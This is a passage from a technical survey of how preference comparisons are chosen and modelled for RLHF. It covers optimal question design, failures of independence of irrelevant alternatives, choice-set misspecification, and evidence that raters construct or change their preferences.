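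The factor p(1 − p) is largest when both answers are equally likely to win and shrinks as one becomes more likely to win. The last column of the table assumes w is 1, so two extra causes make a value gap of 2.

| Value gap | Better answer wins | p(1 − p) | Information about w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 |

Comparing two answers that explain the same number of causes gives no information about how much raters value each cause. With a single feature, a comparison is most informative at a gap of about 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time. By p(1 − p) alone, one comparison between equal answers would count as much as 14 comparisons at a gap of 4.

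Pairs of near-identical answers make poor comparisons for the same reason. If a rater compares answer A with a copy that has one word changed, p(1 − p) is at its maximum, but the answers share almost every feature, so the squared difference is close to zero. Raters also find such pairs hard. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos list poor perception of differences as one cause of noise in people's choices, and a rater who sees no difference may read both answers in full and then guess. A close comparison is most useful when the two answers have similar values but very different features, such as a long, thorough answer and a short, friendly one. The choice then shows how much brevity a rater would give up for thoroughness.

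### Choosing a whole set of questions

Answers differ in many features, and a comparison may give a lot of information about one feature but none about another. Suppose a developer can collect 100 comparisons. Some pairs differ only in thoroughness and others only in length, and each comparison gives 0.25 units of information about the feature that differs. Fifty comparisons of each kind give 12.5 units about each feature. A 90–10 split gives 22.5 units about one feature and 2.5 about the other. A D-optimal design maximises the product of these two amounts, which is about 156 for the even split, 56 for the uneven one and zero if every pair differs in the same feature.

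When pairs differ in several features at once, a D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of a matrix that collects the information about all the feature weights. This minimizes the volume of the ellipsoid of weights that remain plausible after the study.

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extended this idea to questions with any number of answers. Their method, called Dope, has five steps:

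1. The developer describes every answer by a list of numerical features. In the tests on real text, these came from a model that converts text into numbers, and they combined the features of the question with those of the answer.
2. For each question, the developer subtracts the features of every answer from those of every other. Five answers give ten differences, which together describe what a ranking of those answers could teach.
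3. A computer finds how often to ask each question so that the determinant is as large as possible. The problem has no false peaks, so standard software can solve it.
4. The developer draws questions at these frequencies, and raters rank all the answers to each one.
5. The developer fits the weights with the Plackett-Luce model and uses them to order the answers to every question, including those that no rater saw.

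The calculation in step 3 leaves out p(1 − p), which depends on values that nobody knows yet. Mukherjee and colleagues replace it with a lower bound, which weakens their guarantees by a constant factor but lets the developer plan the whole study before collecting any answers. This helps when a vendor schedules its raters weeks ahead. They also tried a design that updates as answers come in, but saw no benefit from it for pairs.

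They prove that the frequencies from step 3 also minimise the largest prediction variance across all questions, which generalises a theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz published in 1960. For d features, the design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions, or 666 for 36 features, however many are available. Random selection does much worse when an important feature is rare. If only one question in 2,000 includes an answer with that feature, a random sample will seldom contain it, while the optimal design asks that question often.

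Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope against random selection, two simpler designs and an earlier active method called APO. On 2,000 questions from Nectar, a dataset of chatbot answers, Dope ordered the answers as well after 150 rankings as the next-best method did after 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's early preference dataset, Dope did as well with 300 comparisons as the next-best methods did with 1,000. The researchers generated the rankings from a Plackett-Luce model fitted to each dataset instead of collecting them from raters, so their choice model was correct by construction.

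A D-optimal design reduces uncertainty even where the better answer is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes questions if the developer only needs to know which answer in each pair is better. Suppose the estimated gap between the answers is 3, give or take 2, for one pair and 0.2, give or take 0.8, for another. The first estimate is less precise, but only the second leaves doubt about which answer is better. Their simpler method subtracts the estimated gap from its margin of error, which gives −1 and 0.6, and selects the pair with the highest result, here the second.

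Zhao and Jun's method can require far fewer comparisons than one based only on precision. For 100 unrelated pairs, of which 99 have a gap of 1 and one has a gap of 0.1, their formulas give 200 comparisons instead of 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. This advantage may not carry over fully to RLHF, where training uses the size of a gap as well as its sign. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model would improve the trained system.

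### Active selection against random pairs

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) put p(1 − p) back into the design with a method they call active reward modelling. The current reward model estimates p for each candidate pair. The developer selects the batch with the largest determinant, collects the choices, retrains the model and repeats. The method uses the numbers the network computes just before its final score as features, because the score is a simple weighted sum of them.

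Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, with answers from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two versions of D-optimal design gave the most stable results and the reward models that best ordered new answers. The researchers report this advantage as learning curves and give no single figure for the labels saved. The weaker methods included one that picks the pairs closest to 50–50, one that picks the most one-sided pairs and one that, like Dope, considers only feature differences. This supports the view that both factors in the formula matter. The results are in some tension with the earlier finding that updating the design brought no benefit for pairs, perhaps because the features in this study changed as the network learned.

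Existing reward models, rather than people, again supplied the choices, and their scores served as the truth. This matters most for the finding that every method became more efficient when it could pair answers to different prompts. In principle, such pairs would show how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another, which comparisons between answers to the same prompt leave open. A reward model can always score an answer about houseplants against one about tax, but people may not be able to compare the two consistently.

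Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos adapted their method, Swiss InfoGain, from Swiss chess tournaments, where each round pairs players with similar scores so that most games are close. Swiss InfoGain selects the pairs of items with the highest estimated p(1 − p). It can ignore feature differences because it keeps a separate score for each item, which makes all pairs equally different.

A simulation tested Swiss InfoGain on 100 items with normally distributed values, using artificial raters who sometimes declared ties. The alternatives included the Bradley-Terry model with random pairs, simple counts of wins, and Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The Bradley-Terry model with random pairs overtook it only after more than 17,500, an 86% saving by the paper's calculation. Comparing every item with every other and counting wins overtook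 it after about 15,000.

Better pairing alone is unlikely to explain a saving of that size. No comparison can have a p(1 − p) above 0.25, and with the spread of values in this simulation, random pairs already average at least 0.17. By this rough measure, perfect pairing would save about a third of the comparisons. The rest may come from how each method turns results into scores. The published procedure stops fitting the Bradley-Terry model after 20 small steps, possibly before reaching the best estimates.

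Tournaments also fit RLHF poorly. With 2,500 comparisons among 100 items, each item appears about 50 times, whereas most answers in preference datasets appear only once or a few times. The developer also has to wait for each round's results before choosing the pairs for the next.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection when the model generates new answers as it learns. The study trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, using AI judges in place of raters. An active method won about as often as random selection and took about 20 times as long per round, though it did protect one small model, Gemma-2B, from occasional collapses in general ability. The extra computing time matters less if human labels are the main expense. The active method also picked pairs with the largest estimated gaps, where p(1 − p) is small, so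 the result is only weak evidence about D-optimal designs.

Evidence from human choices is scarcer, and it does not favour active selection. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on simulated control tasks. Its main experiments used artificial labels that always favoured the option with the higher true reward. With crowdsourced human labels, no active method beat the same method with randomly chosen comparisons, and none of the models predicted the choices well. One possible reason is that a comparison can look uncertain because raters want different things, and asking more raters will not remove that uncertainty.

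### When the candidates are too alike

Selection can only work with the answers that a model has generated. If they all treat a topic the same way, the feature difference is zero, and adding raters won't reveal what people think of the alternative. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but raters cannot express this preference if every candidate is secular.

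To find out how common the problem is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked the best of four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. One answer was a language model's default, and the researchers chose the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a value dimension. They focused on two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

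People's choices varied widely along both dimensions in every country. The researchers then collected answers to the same prompts from 21 language models and used an AI judge to place them on the same scales. In English, almost all the models fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. The main analysis left out cases where people picked the default answer, so it shows that people differ when they choose among contrasting answers, but not how many were dissatisfied with the default.

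Developers normally produce candidates by running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers this way, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values and 30% included one with survival values. Changing the amount of randomness did not reliably help. When they had the model write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a second answer of that kind less likely.

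Deliberately varying the candidates also affected what a system could learn. Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, and had an AI judge choose whichever answer better matched a given value, such as traditional values. Models fine-tuned on independently generated candidates barely moved towards that value, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. When a single model generated deliberately varied candidates, the trained system beat the original on that value in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The judge applied one value much more strictly than a person would, so the effect would probably be smaller with human raters.

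Zhang and colleagues used the same approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset with 233,319 choices by 3,603 paid raters in the five countries. About two thirds of the choices are in languages other than English. Raters picked the best of four answers at each turn of a conversation. On the first turn, three of the four came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was a default answer from a Llama model. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how much raters disagree. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in their own words.

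These findings seem to conflict with Oh and colleagues' explanation that random pairs work well because a modern model's answers are varied enough, but answers can vary a good deal in helpfulness while expressing the same values. A drawback of deliberate variety is that a model told to represent diverse values will write some answers it would otherwise rarely give. Comparisons involving those answers are less informative about how the model behaves now, but they can show whether some people would prefer it to behave differently.

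### Optimal questions under a wrong model

A design is optimal only for a particular model of how raters choose. Suppose a developer assumes that an answer's value rises or falls steadily with its length. The shortest and longest answers differ most in length, so a D-optimal design will mostly pair those. If raters actually prefer medium-length answers and dislike 50 words as much as 1,000, each extreme will win about half the time. The developer will conclude that length doesn't matter, and more of these comparisons will make that conclusion look more certain. Updating the design doesn't help, because results near 50% keep p(1 − p) high, so the design keeps choosing the same pairs. Random pairs would have included medium-length answers, and their wins would have shown that the assumption was wrong.

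Designs that favour near-ties can similarly hide an error in the logistic curve. To check whether the gaps between A, B and C add up, a developer needs comparisons at large gaps as well as small ones. Setting aside part of the budget for random pairs keeps such checks possible but makes the design somewhat less efficient.

When raters hold different values, no method of selecting pairs can guarantee that training produces the best available system. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies people who each follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly but hold different values, and who each answer one comparison. With ten candidate answers, active selection reduces the number of comparisons required by the paper's guarantee to a fifth of the number for random pairs. But the paper also shows, building on work by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang,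 that in the worst case the trained system gives people less value on average than the best available system would, however many comparisons the developer collects and however carefully it chooses the pairs.

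## The view that a choice depends on the options offered

On this view, a rater's choice of answer A means little unless we know which other answers were offered. Stable-value models give answer A the same value whatever the alternatives are, so researchers who use them can misinterpret a choice even when the rater made no mistake.

The dispute is about independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the assumption that the odds of choosing one answer over another do not depend on which other options are offered. The logit and Plackett-Luce formulas both rely on it. IIA can fail because people divide their choices among near-identical options, or because one option changes how attractive another looks.

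### A synonym that splits the vote

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate the problem with a system that guesses people's favourite pet. Suppose half the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, so half choose each when the options are "dog" and "cat". If the question also offers "feline", dog lovers still choose "dog", while cat lovers divide between two words that mean the same to them. The shares should then be 50% for "dog" and 25% each for "cat" and "feline". A logit model gives all three words the same value and predicts a third each. It keeps the odds between "dog" and "cat" at one to one, as IIA requires, although the real odds are now two to one.

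The logit formula fails in this example because it treats the error for each option as independent, when anyone drawn to "cat" is equally drawn to "feline". A random utility model in which the two words share an error would predict the right shares. The example is therefore evidence against the formula that developers use, but not against the idea that people have stable values.

### How split votes mislead training

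Xu and colleagues show that this mistake can train a system to produce what most people don't want. In a version of their main example, 60% of raters want a short answer to a question about houseplants, 40% want a detailed one, and nobody cares about the exact wording. The raters choose from two short answers and one detailed answer. Those who want a short answer split evenly, so each short answer gets 30% of the choices and the detailed answer gets 40%. The fitted model scores the detailed answer higher by ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29, and training then pushes the system toward detailed answers.

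If offered one short and one detailed answer, the same raters would choose the short one 60% of the time, and the model would get the order right. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert choices from larger sets into pairs, which might be more robust but may have other flaws. Whether this works in their example depends on what the raters report. The table shows the gap that each method would estimate from unlimited data. A positive number means the method favours the short answers.

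| What raters report | How the developer fits it | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Better of one short and one detailed answer | Bradley-Terry | +0.41 |
| Best of three | Multinomial logit | −0.29 |
| Best of three | Split into pairs, Bradley-Terry | −0.29 |
| Full ranking of three | Plackett-Luce | +0.69 |
| Full ranking of three | Split into pairs, Bradley-Terry | +0.41 |

Splitting a best-of-three choice into pairs still favours a detailed answer over two short ones. A rater who clicks the detailed answer produces two comparisons in its favour, while a rater who clicks a short answer produces only one against it. A full ranking corrects the imbalance, because raters who want brevity place both short answers above the detailed one. InstructGPT's developers collected full rankings and split them into pairs, which avoids the imbalance in this case.

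Candidates in real datasets come from a model, so the mix varies from question to question. Suppose the model writes the popular kind of answer with probability ζ and each question shows k answers. Xu and colleagues prove that, for three or more answers, training on unlimited data drives the popular kind out completely if the share of people who prefer it is below

F = (ζ − ζᵏ) / (1 − ζᵏ − (1 − ζ)ᵏ)

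This is the average share of places that the popular kind fills in questions that show both kinds. What the model learns in effect depends on whether people choose a kind of answer more often than its share of the places would predict. If 80% of the candidates are of the popular kind, it needs the support of 50% of people when questions show two answers, 60% with three, 66% with four and 77% with nine. Oddly, when questions show more than two answers, the better a model already is at producing what people want, the more support that kind of answer needs.

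The proof covers ordinary reward modelling and DPO, and assumes that people are indifferent between answers of the same kind. Two other methods can fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to make a system's outputs reflect the spread of preferences in a population, treats the log-probability of generating an answer as its reward. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) also compares the probabilities of individual answers. If there are 10 ways to write the kind of answer that 60% of people prefer and 10 ways to write the other kind, inclusive learning correctly produces the popular kind 60% of the time. With 100 ways to write the unpopular kind, the figure falls to 13%. Longer answers can be worded in more ways, so Xu and colleagues expect both methods to favour longer answers.

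They also tested a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the raters and was instructed to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. After training on 800 pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test comparisons. When each training question instead contained one concise and three informative answers, accuracy fell below 50%. The three informative answers had split about 70% of the choices, roughly 23% each, so the concise answer, with about 30%, appeared better than any of them.

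This clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but with only one prompt, simulated raters and a lopsided mix of answers. A developer who shows raters deliberately varied answers, as in the Community Alignment dataset, would be less affected by the mechanism.

### Near-duplicates spread across a dataset

Duplicates can also distort a reward model when no rater sees them together. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapt a principle from voting theory, independence of clones, to datasets of pairwise comparisons. The principle is that adding a copy of a candidate should not change who wins an election. In a comparison dataset, a near-copy might be the same answer with one adjective replaced by a synonym.

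Their definition represents each answer as a point in a space of features. A learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that when an answer is added within ε of an existing one, the two answers' scores differ by at most δ and no existing answer's score changes by more than δ. The definition assumes representative data, meaning that the recorded win rates match those in the whole population.

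The standard method fails this test. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with a population of three kinds of people, in shares of 40%, 30% and 30%. Each kind follows the Bradley-Terry model but has different values for three answers, here called P, Q and R. The table gives the win rates in the whole population, counting an answer's win rate against itself as 0.50.

| Answer | Against P | Against Q | Against R | Total | Total with a copy of R |
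|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Q | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| R | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

When every pair is equally represented, the fitted scores put the answers in the same order as these totals, with P first. Once the dataset includes a copy of R, results against R count twice, and Q moves ahead because it does well against R. This happens even though no rater changed their mind and every question compared only two answers. The effect depends on raters having different values. If they all shared one set of Bradley-Terry values, the fitted scores would converge on those values with or without the copy. This group is also especially unstable because its majority preferences form a cycle in which P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P.

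The remedy is to weight each answer by the share of the feature space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. The method then multiplies the training loss for each comparison by the weights of both answers. A near-copy takes most of its weight from the answer it resembles. In the example, if the two copies of R share the weight that R had alone, P returns to first place. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust to approximate clones if the value each rater assigns to an answer changes no faster than some fixed rate as the answer's features change.

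To illustrate the result, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method scored romance highest on the original data and art highest after they added near-copies. The weighted method gave nearly the same scores both times.

They note that their case study does not show how common clones are in real datasets. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, while most real answers appear only once, so they suggest grouping similar answers first. Choosing the feature space is a harder practical problem. A text embedding represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, and adding "not" to a sentence about watering a plant might barely change those numbers while reversing the advice.

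### When one option makes another look better

Other failures of IIA are more serious for the stable-value view because people change how they judge the same option. One is the attraction effect, also called the decoy effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than an existing one makes the existing one more popular. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1982 paper by Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto. Suppose raters are evenly divided between a thorough houseplant answer and a brief one. The developer then adds a third answer that resembles the thorough one but leaves out a likely cause. If the attraction effect applies, more raters will now choose the thorough answer.

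A shared error cannot explain this. In any random utility model, an answer that makes the best impression among three also makes the best impression in any pair of them that includes it. Adding an option therefore cannot make any of the others more likely to be chosen. Economists call this property regularity, and the attraction effect violates it.

In the compromise effect, people favour an option because it lies between two extremes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander (2017), in *Comparison-Based Choices*, describe a choice between a mediocre product at $10, a good one at $15 and an excellent one at $20. People tend to choose the good one. If an outstanding product at $25 replaces the mediocre one, they become more likely to choose the excellent one. A person with a fixed order of preference would rank the good and excellent products the same way in both sets. Raters might favour a medium-length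 chatbot answer when the other two are very short and very long.

These studies don't show whether attraction and compromise effects occur when people judge AI outputs, or how large the effects would be. Xu and colleagues and Procaccia and colleagues both used AI models as raters, and they studied duplicates rather than either effect. The human choices behind *DeepHalo* concern travel and hotels. A cheap, direct test would have one group of raters compare two answers and another group see the same two answers with a decoy.

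### Letting value depend on the choice set

A model can drop IIA by letting an option's value depend on what appears with it. A separate value for every option in every possible set would fit any pattern of choices, but the number of values roughly doubles with each new option. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, propose a cheaper version, the context-dependent utility model (CDM). It adds up the effects of the other options one at a time:

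value of x in set C = v(x) + sum of u(x, z) over every other option z in C

Here v(x) is the basic value of option x, and u(x, z) is how much the presence of z raises or lowers it. The logit formula turns these adjusted values into probabilities.

In the pet example, all three words can have a basic value of 0. "Cat" and "feline" each lower the other's value by ln 2, or 0.69, when both are offered. In the three-option question, the weights are 1 for "dog" and 0.5 for each of the other words, which gives shares of 50%, 25% and 25%. A pairwise choice between "dog" and "cat" remains even. An attraction effect would be a positive u(x, z), where z is the decoy. The same pairwise terms can produce a compromise effect if, in each set, an extreme option raises the value of the middle one.

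The ordinary logit model is the special case of the CDM in which other options have no effect, so a developer can test IIA by checking whether the CDM's extra terms improve the fit by more than chance would. Seshadri and colleagues applied the test to surveys of travel around San Francisco, with 5,029 choices of how to get to work and 3,157 of how to go shopping. The test rejected IIA with a p-value of 10⁻⁷. The CDM also predicted held-out choices better than a mixture of several logit models, which represents a population with different tastes. This makes differences between people a less likely explanation, but it is still possible because the researchers didn't assign travel options at random, and people with access to a car may have different tastes from people without one.

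The CDM needs a term for every ordered pair of options. That would be useless for chatbot answers, which are almost all new. A lower-dimensional version describes each option by two short lists of numbers, one for its own appeal and one for its effect on others, but it still has to learn these from choices that include the option. DeepHalo instead works from an option's features, much as a reward model does:

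1. A network converts the features of each option into a list of numbers.
2. The model averages these lists over the choice set to summarise what is on offer.
3. It adjusts each option's list according to the summary.
4. It repeats the averaging and adjusting. Each round adds effects that depend on one more option, so the number of rounds limits how complicated the effects can be.
5. It computes a value for each option from its final list.

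Limiting the rounds makes the result easier to interpret. On the San Francisco shopping data, a version that allowed effects from at most two other options at a time fit almost exactly as well as the full one, which suggests that more complicated effects hardly matter there.

The gain from modelling context looks smaller when the comparison is with a flexible model that ignores context, rather than with a simple logit model. *DeepHalo* includes a test on 81,086 travel choices in London, with features such as cost and travel time for each option. The reported scores correspond to a typical probability (geometric mean) for the chosen option of 42% under the logit model and 53% under DeepHalo. RUMnet, a flexible model in which other options have no effect on an option's value, reached 51%. Most of DeepHalo's improvement over logit therefore seems to come from using the features better, and only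 about two percentage points from modelling context.

Choice-set effects need not greatly increase the number of questions needed to learn how a person chooses. Kleinberg and colleagues study a person who always picks the option in a certain position along one dimension, such as the middle-length answer of three. By repeatedly replacing the chosen answer with a new one, a developer can find the shortest and longest answers, which this person never picks. If every later question includes the longest answer, the person always picks the longer of the other two, so the developer can sort all the answers using a number of questions that grows no faster than for ordinary sorting. The developer learns the order of lengths and the person's habit, which are enough to predict every choice but don't give each answer a stable value. The method assumes error-free choices and a single dimension, so it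 shows what is possible but is not a procedure for RLHF.

### When the learner is wrong about the options

To use a model that takes the choice set into account, researchers have to know which options were in the set, but for most kinds of human feedback nobody writes them down. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes reading every kind of feedback as a choice from a set, even when the person doesn't think of it as one. For example, someone who turns a robot off has chosen this over letting it continue, and someone who pushes its arm away has chosen one correction from all the pushes they could have made.

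The framework has two parts: the set of things the person could have done, and a rule that connects each of them to the robot behaviour it stands for. The probability of a piece of feedback c is then

P(c) = e^(β·r(c)) / sum of e^(β·r(c′)) over every option c′ in the set

where r is the average reward of the behaviour that an option stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. For a comparison of two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry model with an adjustable scale. For other feedback, the learner has to guess what belongs in the sum.

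Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examine what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shop sells an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper packet with dull packaging and more peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. With the correct choice set, the robot would have learned nothing, because a set with one option allows only one choice.

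The researchers compared different errors by simulating people who demonstrated routes across a grid with a goal and patches of lava. The robot assumed one set of possible routes while the simulated person chose from another. The table shows the average regret, which is how much worse the robot performed than it would have with the correct set. Each average covers 24 cases.

| Was the best option open to the person? | The robot's assumed set | Average regret |
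|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes extra options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Includes extra options | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

When the best option was available to the person, the robot's errors about which options the person had did almost no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if the person would pick the same option from either of two sets and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the reverse. The harm from one mistake is then offset by the benefit of the opposite mistake. A single mistake can still do harm, and the errors may not cancel out if a developer always errs in the same direction.

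The worst errors occurred when the person lacked the best option and the robot also left out poor options that the person had rejected. In one case, a person with two bad routes chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that the only alternatives were shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava. Such reversals were rare, and the median regret was zero for every kind of error, but the largest single value was 24.7. The researchers suggest erring toward too large a set of options, because the person's choice is then less likely to look like the worst one available. The peanuts example shows the limit of this advice, because if a person had only one option, any better option that the learner adds will make that choice look bad.

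These were simulated people with mostly random choice sets, but the same error can occur in a best-of-three question about AI outputs, because the interface records which answers it displayed, not which ones the rater read. Suppose the houseplant answers have values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and a third of raters never scroll down to answer A. Under the logit model, A's share of the choices drops from 51% to 34%, while B's rises from 31% to 41%, so the developer would conclude that B is better. Randomizing the order would spread the loss evenly across the answers and preserve the correct ranking, but the estimated gaps would still be too small.

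Feedback from ordinary users is more ambiguous because the database does not record the alternatives. A user who presses thumbs-up has chosen that over pressing thumbs-down or doing nothing, and may also be comparing the answer with another chatbot's or with what they expected.

### How far pairs solve the problem

Most developers who rely on IIA show raters only two answers, which is a reasonable defence. With only two options, a synonym can't split the vote unless it replaces one of them, and there is no room for a decoy or a second extreme. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, choice-set effects require at least three options. Xu and colleagues found that reward modelling and DPO learned the majority's preference when questions contained two answers, and they acknowledge that IIA does little visible harm in the most common version of RLHF.

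The defence covers fewer cases than it seems to. Procaccia and colleagues' example used only pairs, but duplicates still changed which answer came first because they were spread across the dataset. A dataset of pairs may also come from raters who saw more than two answers, as InstructGPT's did. Any attraction or compromise effect would then have shaped the ranking before the developers split it into pairs. Splitting a ranking can undo the effect of a divided vote, as in the earlier example, but it can't recover the judgement a rater would have made without seeing the other answers.

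Pairwise comparisons alone also cannot establish that IIA holds. Seshadri and colleagues prove that the context effects in their model cannot be determined from choice sets of a single size. If A beats B 62% of the time, A may have a higher basic value, or B's presence may make A look better. The developer can still check whether the gaps between A, B and C add up, and a circular pattern would show that something is wrong. But context effects that happen to add up would pass this check. Separating them from basic values would require some raters to judge the same answers in sets of another size, such as threes.

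The difference matters because chatbot users normally see one answer at a time. A rater comparing two answers about a houseplant may choose one because only it explains how to check the roots, while a user who sees the other answer alone may never miss the explanation. If value depends on the choice set, a comparison measures how well an answer does against the other answer, and the developer still has to assume that the same qualities make it valuable on its own.

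## The view that the question helps to make the preference

Some researchers doubt that raters have a preference between two chatbot answers until somebody asks for one. A person who has never thought about how a chatbot should discuss a celebrity's character can still pick one of two answers within seconds, and the pick may not reflect a view they already held. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often choose without a prior view, especially on questions about values. They regard collecting preferences as a kind of survey, and think developers should test whether raters' answers measure preferences before deciding how to combine them. The conference listing gives the paper a different subtitle, "Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem".

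Teaching on RLHF already includes part of this view. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists weaknesses of preference data, including that preferences drift during and after labelling and that they depend on context and framing. It then presents the Bradley-Terry model as the standard way to turn preferences into scores.

### Evidence from surveys and psychology

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Ghafouri and colleagues summarise the study as showing that many people answered almost at random when asked again months later. Researchers call answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers changes sharply when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.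 Most question formats that AI developers use lack this option. A tie button is a poor substitute, because a tie means that two answers are equally good, while a rater without an opinion doesn't know whether they are.

A constructed preference reflects what a person thinks, but the person forms it while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people don't carry a complete ranking of options in their heads, but build preferences from the considerations that seem relevant at the time. In a well-known example he published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, people who chose option A over option B gave B the higher number when they valued each option separately. If people had consulted the same stored values both times, the two methods should have put the options in the same order.

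Wording can also change an answer. People choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), which applies survey research to the labelling of training data, notes that asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television produces different results from asking whether it should "allow" them.

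People can also be wrong about what they chose. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between faces, then secretly swapped the faces. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave confident, detailed reasons for choices they had not made. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapts this test to RLHF raters. The original result is relevant to datasets in which raters explain their choices, such as Community Alignment, because a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the rater held the preference beforehand.

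This view does not necessarily contradict the random utility models. On one account of political opinion, people hold many considerations about a topic and draw on a few of them each time someone asks. Thurstone's raters, whose impressions vary from one judgement to the next, would behave similarly. If the considerations come from the same pool each time, answer A will beat answer B at a steady rate, and a developer can treat that rate as a measure of value. The two views lead to different predictions when the question changes. Suppose A wins 62 of 100 comparisons under one wording and 45 of 100 under another that should mean the same thing. Random error alone is unlikely to explain that difference, and the developer has no obvious reason to trust one win rate more than the other.

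### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four types and suggest a treatment for each:

- Non-attitudes carry no information about values, so developers should exclude them or give them less weight.
- Constructed preferences carry some information. They call for better questions and cautious interpretation.
- Measurement artefacts come from a failure of the task itself, such as a rater who misunderstood it. Developers should repair the task or screen the raters.
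- Genuine preferences, which may be strong or weak, are suitable for training.

A single answer doesn't show which type it is, so the researchers propose four checks. A developer can repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or ask several questions about the same underlying value. In their scheme, answers that change over time suggest non-attitudes, and answers that change with the wording suggest constructed preferences. Answers that change with the order of the options suggest that raters are saving effort or failing to do the task properly.

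These checks don't detect when raters interpret the same word differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each could answer consistently and pass every check, while the developer mistakes their different interpretations for different values.

Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable answers when one response is clearly better than the other. They are most concerned about judgements of harm, political neutrality, emotional support and controversial advice.

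### Scores that changed

Ghafouri and colleagues used two public datasets to find out how often raters are inconsistent. PRISM's raters scored chatbot replies during conversations, and PluriHarms' raters scored how harmful requests to a chatbot would be, both on scales of roughly 100 points. The researchers used a text embedding to find pairs of similar prompts that the same rater had scored. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they required at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no rater saw the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the differences within pairs.

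By this rule, 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both figures include differences that a perfectly consistent rater could produce.

In PRISM, the researchers matched pairs by prompt, although the raters were scoring replies. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies. In the others, the rater had scored two different replies and could consistently like one more than the other. In an appendix, about 55% of a much larger pool of PRISM pairs are inconsistent. That rate is nearly the same at similarity thresholds of 0.6 and 1.0, which again suggests that many pairs contain different replies to matching prompts.

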